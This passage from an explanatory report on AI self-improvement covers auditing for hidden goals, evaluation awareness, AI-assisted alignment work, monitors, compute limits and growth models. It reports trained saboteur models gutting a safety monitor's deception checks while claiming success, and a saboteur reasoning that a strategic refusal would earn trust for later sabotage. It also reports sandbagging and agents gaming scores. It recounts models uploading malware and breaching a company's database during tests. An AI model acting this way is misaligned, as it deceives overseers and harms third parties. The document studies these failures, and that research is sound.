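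Tools that inspect a model's internals did less well than the best prompting tools. They raised average success on the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one that pushed a model's activations towards honesty lowered overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. Results also depended heavily on how the model had acquired the flaw. With the best tool, the investigator found up to 86.6% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. The tool lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. An auditor of a real model does not know how any hidden goal arose, so these figures do not give the probability of finding it. There was also reason to be sure in these tests that the model was hiding exactly one thing, which is not usually the case.

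Anthropic ran a blind audit closer to its real procedure. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and used two harmless versions for comparison (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model, using the settings of a normal pre-release audit. Bowman, who plays a similar part in the real audits, then had two hours with the results, without knowing which models were which. He identified all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each harmless model less than 50%.

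Some of the sabotage was blatant. One model, asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the functions that checked for deception and reported that the job was done. Even so, the automated auditor working alone identified only one of the three models that committed sabotage. It had usually flagged the individual incriminating conversations, but they had little effect on its average scores because there were thousands of other conversations, many with some lesser misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations himself.

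Treutlein and colleagues call these saboteurs overt because nobody had trained them to evade an audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors did much worse against models that a rival team had built to conceal their abilities. The auditors classified one model in five correctly after 160 person-hours, and two in five after another 80.

### Why passing a test is weak evidence

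In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how an AI with bad goals could pass every test. While it is weak, cooperating serves its goals, because people would switch off or retrain an AI that misbehaved. Once it is strong enough to prevent this, it stops cooperating. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Until then, the AI would behave like one with good goals.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence of acceptable goals if the model can recognise the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that auditors are 90% confident that a model's goals are acceptable, and that any model with acceptable goals passes. If a model with bad goals has only a 20% chance of passing, a pass raises their confidence to about 98%. If such a model can usually recognise the test and behave well in it, and so has a 95% chance of passing, a pass raises their confidence to only about 90.5%. Running the same test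 a thousand times does not help much if the model recognises it each time.

A model can deceive auditors in this way only if it can tell when it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is measurable and has been growing. In one OpenAI training run in 2025, measured awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model can notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so this figure does not mean that a fifth of the model's good behaviour was insincere. However, measurements based on a model's written reasoning miss any suspicion it does not write down.

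A model's motive is harder to measure than its awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's blind audit, one of the models trained to sabotage reasoned the way Bostrom described. Under pressure to release another model without permission, it considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. It refused. Because this model was trained to sabotage, the case does not show that ordinary training produces such plans, but it does show that a model of early 2026 could think of the strategy. The refusal would have looked like good behaviour to anyone who had not read the model's reasoning.

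Tests can mislead even when the model has no plan of this kind. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during misconfigured tests. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when they made the evidence unambiguous.

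Anthropic found no sign that a model in any of the incidents had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done, so the incidents were not treacherous turns. They still count against practical assurance because the company had audited its models before release and, in its own words, the audits "did not warn us". It had never run a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation, but it has since added one.

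The new test is meant to show how models would act on the real internet, but its results may not carry over. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30%. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about concluding that they would act the same way on the real internet, and it describes building evaluations that represent how a model will behave in use as an open research problem.

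### How long verification takes

Strict verification has progressed too little to estimate how long it would take. Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine in 2003, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in 2013, and in 2025 Demski and colleagues were still offering sketches about idealised agents. None of this work applies to a trained language model. Until someone finds a method that does, anyone who insists on strict verification before launch should treat the time to verify as unlimited.

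The time needed for practical assurance depends on how deeply the auditors look. Developers generally complete their pre-release testing in days or weeks. A blind audit for overt sabotage took one person two hours once the automated conversations were ready. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend and access to confidential information and staff. A reasonable estimate is therefore a few weeks for a careful check by the developer, and two or three months for an outside investigation of known problems.

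However, a developer can finish a test and not notice a problem in the results until months later. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July and reported three incidents, but that search missed a set of transcripts. It found the fourth incident while gathering material for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. By the time Anthropic noticed this serious misbehaviour, which had been in its own records for seven months, it had trained more capable models, including Mythos 5.

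Each new model also requires some checks to be repeated, because evidence about the old model applies to the new one only if the two are alike in the relevant way. Some knowledge carries over, including the tests, the tools and a list of things to look for. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident had generally declined across its released models, and it has some evidence that additional alignment training was responsible. But Mythos 5 was an outlier, so it would have been a mistake to infer its behaviour from the general trend. The company could not find a single cause.

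Verifying one generation also depends on the generation before it. Treutlein and colleagues explain that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to write research code, generate training data, monitor other AI agents and help judge whether new models are aligned. If one of those models had undetected bad goals, it could weaken the checks on its successor, so auditors of the new model would need some assurance about the old one too. Any verification left unfinished for one generation becomes part of the work of verifying the next, unless something such as a waiting period or a required safety case delays the next training run.

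### Whether AI can do the checking

AI might shorten verification as it shortens other research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a large test of whether AI agents can repair alignment failures in other models. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power seeking and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and sharing the results.

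Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). A method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark would score 0.5. They combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

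The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. On deception they closed 85% on average, while the proposals of six experienced researchers closed 20%. The gains held on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. Still, an agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

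In the experiment most relevant to a self-improvement loop, Claude Sonnet 5 (ECI 156) tried to align a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 (ECI 158) that had not yet received most of its normal alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. If results like this hold up, a developer could do in days some of the alignment training that now takes much longer, and could begin before the new model was finished. But the two models were close in ability, so the result is only weak evidence about aligning a far more capable successor.

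Repairing known failures is different from verifying goals. The agents had a benchmark for every failure and worked to raise the score, so they could not work on failures that were new or too rare to have a benchmark. The mixture of signals that misled Mythos 5 was such a failure until Anthropic discovered it. A high score is also weaker evidence about goals when researchers have used that score to choose the training. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, Sonnet 5 was optimising the results of an automated behavioural audit, and the 65% comes from the same audit. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness in that experiment, which removes one way to score well without good goals, but only to the extent that they could measure that awareness. They also did not test whether the improvements persist through further large-scale training on other tasks, which a new model normally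 gets.

The agents themselves need checking. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent had re-run a method hoping to get a better score by chance, and none of the methods the study reports came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection. An AI monitor can also share the weaknesses of the model it watches. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled them too.

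AI has clearly made some of the work faster. A first scan searched 481 million transcripts, which no human team could have done, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. But AI agents can also speed up capability research, so they shorten the time to verify relative to the time to danger only if they speed up verification more. Chen and colleagues suspect they speed up capability research more, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training, and most of their behavioural audits were conversations of at most five turns. By contrast, the runs in which Claude models broke into real systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Auditors with more computers can watch many such runs at once, but each run still has to last long enough for the failure to appear.

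## Checking whether physics and hardware allow a launch, and who could make one

The laws of physics allow far more computation than any machine performs today, so they do not prevent anyone from launching a self-improvement loop. Existing hardware is a tighter limit. In 2026 a handful of companies have enough chips to train a leading model from scratch, but many more people have enough to start from a model someone else trained.

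### What physics permits

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat whenever it erases a bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Seth Lloyd of MIT explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one, so the information in an erased bit must go either into another bit or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. An operation such as NOT doesn't have to release any heat, because the input can be worked out from the output, but AND does, because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs.

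Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. A rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), uses this to estimate how many operations a chip could perform per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 managed about 10¹³, three million times fewer. Forethought expects the present kind of chip to become only about 200 times more efficient, so most of the remaining improvement would require a new technology. A computer could in principle exceed even Landauer's limit, because Charles Bennett showed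 in 1973 that any calculation can be done using only operations that erase nothing.

Lloyd derives a second limit, on speed. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass (E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't change the total, because each component then works more slowly. Real computers are far slower than this, because almost all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to store each bit. Lloyd cautions that computers may never reach the limit. The limit is too high to rule out anything a developer might want to build.

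The human brain is better evidence because it exists. People do AI research with brains that run on about 20 watts, so the laws of nature allow a machine to do it without filling a data centre. But evolution took a very long time to produce the brain, and knowing that it uses little power doesn't help an engineer write equivalent software.

### Comparing a brain with a chip

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts on how much computation would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives most weight to a method that counts signals between brain cells:

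1. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. A computer might need between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each signal.
4. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and gives a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He stresses that the science is far from settled. For example, some detailed models of single neurons would imply about 10²¹ for the whole brain.

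An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. One chip therefore matches one brain on Carlsmith's central estimate, a hundred brains at the low end of his range, and a hundredth of a brain at the high end. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. That is roughly 670 watts per H100, more than thirty times what a brain uses.

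Nobody can get a human-level researcher just by plugging in an H100, because thinking requires more than operations. It also requires memory. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needed just one byte, a model of the brain would take up 100 terabytes, over a thousand times the 80 gigabytes on an H100. In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith mentions a neuroscientist whose computer lacked the memory to store the connections in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate them at every step. Chips also sit idle if data cannot reach them fast enough.

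The larger obstacle is software. Carlsmith compares his estimate to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not how to build a bridge. A cleverer design might also need fewer. Today's developers create their software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites took about 10¹⁹ operations to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it needs to classify a picture.

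### How long a training run takes

Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. Together they deliver

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations then takes 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days. A smarter AI cannot shorten that run by thinking faster, though it might design a run that needs fewer operations.

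The largest data centres of late 2026 could do the same run much faster. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon and Anthropic use, first at about 1,037 megawatts in November, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch had forecast in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. The forecast is plausible because Epoch AI reports that the record computing power for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Growing at that rate from 100,000 H100s in September 2024, the record would reach about 1.3 million by November 2026. With 1.4 million H100s, the example run would take ten days instead of 72.

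In practice, developers use larger clusters to train larger models. A run ten times the size would take Colossus 2 about 103 days. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, which is one reason they think a takeoff within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely.

The 72 days are a minimum only for retraining a model of that size from scratch on that cluster. An AI can also improve through further training of an existing model, which takes much less computation, or through better tools and instructions, which may take almost none. Davidson and colleagues report an estimate that selected improvements of this kind each had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 5 to 30. They think a developer could implement and test some of them in a day. Computing power adjusted for software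 efficiency, or effective compute, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a gain of 5 to 30 times equals roughly 8 to 18 months of ordinary progress. But developers already use many of these methods, and the gains from new ones will eventually shrink.

Running more copies of a model requires no further training. When a training run finishes, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies of the new model, and more copies can do more research even if each one is no smarter. A launch could therefore make considerable progress during its first 72 days. The more the improvement depends on new models, the more training time slows the whole loop.

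### A seed AI on a small computer

The older picture of a seed AI does not involve large clusters. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) writes that such an AI must have access to its own code, have a model of itself, and conclude that its goal calls for self-improvement. Turchin adds that dangerous self-improvement could begin in a program that is good at little besides writing code. Such a program might run on one machine in someone's house, where no regulator would notice it.

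This does not work with present methods if the program has to train a leading model. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 40,000 years for the run that takes a large cluster 72 days. But people learn far more efficiently than AI models do. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, or about 30 years for a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table compares a large training run with one as efficient as human learning.

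| H100s, at 40% utilisation | Large training run (5 × 10²⁶ operations) | Human lifetime of learning (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 29 days |
| 200,000 | 72 days | 3.5 hours |
| 1.4 million | 10 days | 30 minutes |

The shortest times are unrealistic because some training steps have to happen in order and developers can't divide a small job efficiently among a million chips. A single chip would need a human lifetime to learn as much as a person does. A seed AI starting from nothing on a small computer would have to discover a learning method far better than the brain's while it was still weak. This is physically possible, but no existing program gives reason to expect it.

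A thousand chips would be enough to make a human-efficient method dangerous, and a small company or a university could rent that many. A large developer, or perhaps its AI, would most likely be the first to find such a method. Once the method leaked, the number of people able to train a human-level AI from scratch could rise from a handful to thousands, with no new hardware.

### Hardware overhang and the room left in software

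A hardware overhang is a large stock of chips that better software could suddenly put to much greater use. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) call this a "computing overhang". They imagine that computers keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence remain very hard to find. When somebody found them, there would already be enough hardware to run more AIs than there are people, and some of those AIs might think thousands or millions of times faster than humans.

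At one H100 per brain, the chips that existed in January 2026 could run about 15 million minds, far fewer than the human population. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, they could run 1.5 billion. The overhang also differs from the one Muehlhauser and Bostrom described, because developers bought these chips to run AI and are already using them. The remaining overhang is the difference between how much the software gets out of the chips now and how much it could.

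Forethought's 2025 research note estimates that software could improve by a factor of about a trillion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a more detailed estimate. It starts with an AI that can do all of AI research and assumes that training it took 10²⁸ operations. Forethought estimates that this is 10,000 times what human learning takes, with a range of 100 to a million. It then lists ways in which human learning itself could improve.

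| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data, since people live too briefly to train their brains fully | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant to the work | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of the differences between people | 3 to 10 times |
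| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Communicating directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the top figure to 10 because it thought the list might count some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

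Forethought admits that these figures involve a good deal of guesswork. The first row assumes that the brain follows a rule derived from language models, which need about 20 pieces of data per adjustable number, but the brain may not follow that rule. The gains would also be much larger than any seen so far. Forethought reports that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and found no example of a much bigger gain. The figures also don't mean that anyone could train today's best model with a trillionth of the computation, because Forethought estimated how capable a model could become with a fixed amount of training, not the least training needed to produce a given ability.

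Still, even the low end of 6 orders of magnitude would give a developer that bought no more chips the equivalent of six years of AI progress at recent rates. Forethought quotes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase might take a company from 30,000 AIs as good as top human experts, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, to 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times faster. According to Forethought, sceptics including Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion driven by software alone would last for more than one order of magnitude. They question whether the research would keep producing gains, so showing that there is room for improvement in theory does not answer their objection.

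Better chips could add another 6 orders of magnitude before reaching Landauer's limit, and more factories and solar power on Earth could add about 5. But someone would have to build the chips and factories, so these gains would come much later than the first software improvements and matter less to whether a launch could begin with 2026 hardware.

### Who could make a launch

The leading developers have everything they need to start a self-improvement loop: an advanced model, staff who know how to train the next one, and a very large number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks five of these developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. But some depend on other companies for their chips. Epoch lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, so Anthropic could not run a loop there if SpaceXAI switched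 off the power.

A government could launch a loop by funding its own project or taking control of a developer. It can also keep a project secret and compel companies to take part, but it could impose a stop more easily than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that a software-driven explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI computing power and most leading developers are. China and the Gulf states would have a better chance if progress depended on building factories and power stations quickly.

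Open-weight models give many more people a starting point. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, remove its safeguards and train it further. In 2026 the best of them are about four months behind the best closed models. If a closed model becomes able to do AI research without people, and the gap stays the same, an open-weight model will be able to do so within about four months. Anyone with enough hardware could then use it to start a self-improvement loop, and its developer could not withdraw it after publishing it. Most people would not have enough hardware. Someone with 1,000 H100s has 0.5% of the computing power in the 72-day example, which is enough to run and adjust a model but not to train its successor from scratch with current methods.

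The gap could also matter much more if the leader speeds up. At the recent rate of progress, effective compute a little more than doubles in four months. If a developer's loop made progress ten times faster, four months would bring more than three years of progress at the old rate, and people using open-weight models would be far behind. Depending on the danger level, they might still be able to launch something dangerous, but it would face much more capable opposition.

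A thief who copied a developer's weights would avoid the training run. The stolen model might be unreleased, and so more advanced than any open-weight model. The thief would still need chips, so theft is most useful to a government or large company that has hardware but a weaker model. An AI that copied itself to outside computers would also be short of chips.

### Why someone might launch without verification

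A developer might launch because it fears that a rival will do so first. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected this, arguing that if one team builds a human-level AI and confines it, other teams are probably close behind and may be less careful, and that governments would see the advantage of being first. The fear is reasonable, because Davidson and colleagues think that a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company.

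However, being first helps only if the launch goes well. Suppose a developer thinks its own unverified launch has a 30% chance of disaster and a rival's has a 40% chance (these numbers are invented). If the rival is certain to launch, going first reduces the danger from 40% to 30%. If the rival is only 50% likely to launch, waiting carries a 20% chance of disaster, and going first raises it to 30%. On these numbers, going first is safer only if the rival is more than 75% likely to launch. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of any verification the developer could finish while it waited. If both sides overestimate how likely the other is to launch, each may launch out of fear that the other will, and a rule that binds only one of them does not remove that fear.

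A second reason is rescue from death and other dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases, reverse ageing, and help to prevent wars and engineered pandemics. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If nobody aged, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

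(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and Bostrom does not conclude that developers should accept that risk. He then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk, and in most of his cases the best delay is no more than a few years. He also expects safety research to go fastest once people have the advanced system itself to study, with very rapid gains in the first weeks or months, so he tends to favour reaching that point quickly and then pausing. In a version with safety tests, a system with an 80% risk fails each test 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk fails 10% of the time, so the developer can wait longer when the results are bad. The tests help only if decision-makers are willing to change their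 plans in response to the results.

This is a case against a long delay, but it gives little support to launching an unverified system. Bostrom's pause requires the system to stay the same or improve slowly while people examine it. If the developer has already started a fast self-improvement loop, the system will change during the examination, and the most productive period for safety research may end before much research is done. Less capable AI might also provide some of the benefits. Bostrom notes that an effective treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence could justify a considerably later launch.

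The argument also depends on counting only people alive now, as Bostrom acknowledges. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that a judgement of the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors. If future generations count, extinction would be vastly worse than the loss of everyone now alive, and Bostrom points to his 2003 work showing that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would quote the result as support for acceleration although it assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems". Someone replied in defence of studying one part of ethics at a time. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, went further in *Full speed ahead* and called the case for acceleration abhorrent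 in present circumstances.

People also differ in what they stand to gain from a launch. Bostrom calculates that someone with ten years to live should accept a risk of up to 99.3%, and he acknowledges that the old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy do. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. A company head who hopes to escape death might therefore launch at a risk that most people exposed to it would refuse.

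Finally, a more intelligent AI may not have better goals, so its goals would still need to be verified. Yudkowsky once believed that greater intelligence would lead to better goals, but later abandoned the view. The argument for it is that if there are truths about what is right, a superintelligence will discover them sooner than people will and act on them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reply that an AI can use intelligence to search for effective plans whatever its goal is. Knowing what people consider right, or even what is right, does not by itself make an agent want to do it, and many intelligent people behave badly. Turchin thinks intelligence and goals may not be completely separate, since an AI will develop the abilities its goal requires, but says this does not make the AI any safer.

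A related view is that people have no right to impose their values on their successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested thinking of advanced machines as humanity's "mind children". Muehlhauser and Bostrom partly agree. They point out that if the ancient Greeks had permanently fixed their values in a machine, later generations would have seen the result as a tragedy, so an AI's goals should leave room for moral progress. But launching an AI with unverified goals does not ensure such progress, and could just as easily produce one that uses all its hardware to calculate the digits of pi. People who are willing to hand over the future would still need to check that the AI will do something worthwhile with it.

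## Calculating how fast self-improvement could run

When AI does the research that produces better AI, progress can speed up because better AI can do more research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, which slows progress down. Economists have an equation for innovation that shows which effect is stronger and how long a given amount of progress would take.

### The growth equation

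The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its usual form it is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

- A is the efficiency of the software. It doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computation.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A increases.
- L is the amount of research labour.
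- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. Human researchers can sustain steady growth only if their number keeps increasing.

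Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and the greater difficulty divides it by 1.41, so growth becomes about 7% faster. Under this equation, Good's intelligence explosion happens only if r is above 1.

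Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

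### How long ten doublings would take

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings would take at that rate if the first takes either two months or one month.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings if the first takes 2 months | Ten doublings if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 28 months | 14 months |
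| 0 | The same | 20 months | 10 months |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 15 months | 7 months |
| 0.3 | 19% shorter | 9 months | 5 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain equals roughly three years of ordinary progress.

Over ten doublings, the length of the first doubling matters as much as whether growth accelerates. A loop that slows down but starts with a one-month doubling finishes in 14 months, slightly before one that speeds up (λ − β = 0.1) but starts with a two-month doubling. Acceleration matters more as the number of doublings grows. Over twenty doublings, the loop that speeds up would take 22 months and the one that slows down 42.

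The equation is useful only until software approaches its limits, because r must then fall. If the equation held forever, a loop with λ − β = 0.3 and a first doubling of two months would reach infinite efficiency in less than 11 months, which is impossible. The equation also does not specify how many doublings separate today's models from a dangerous one.

### Estimates of r

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This means people can estimate it before AI does all the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. Over several decades, the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4,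 though Eth and Davidson advise taking this with a large grain of salt. The other estimates they report come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a standard type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
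| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's fields to advanced AI. The estimate for that field has a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best evidence is compatible with self-improvement either slowing down or becoming an intelligence explosion. The range would be wider if the number of researchers were a poor measure of research effort.

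These figures cover only efficiency in training or in solving a fixed problem. AI also improves through better fine-tuning and tools, and through new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think each of these two sources could as much as double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year for their experiments and an AI working with a fixed number would not.

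Software could still improve quickly in a fizzle. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They guess that this is similar to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems of 2025, including gains from more chips and spending, but in their example the AI can already do all of AI research at the start. With an r of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both examples set λ to 1, which leaves out the effect of duplicated work.

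Later work has mostly added reasons for doubt. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges lie on both sides of 1, and they call the underlying measures of research effort and results very imperfect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the existing estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a model. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running. Economists have also tested such growth models only against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion.

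The hardest problem is separating the effects of better software from those of more chips, since the two grew together. Some software improvements, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such improvements may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, and that most software progress might actually be improvement in data quality. If so, an AI confined to a fixed number of chips might find far fewer improvements than the historical record implies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they kept buying more chips, in which case an AI with a fixed number would look for other methods and might find them. Epoch AI also thinks some earlier analyses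 of an explosion relied on overly conservative estimates, so not all corrections would lower r.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

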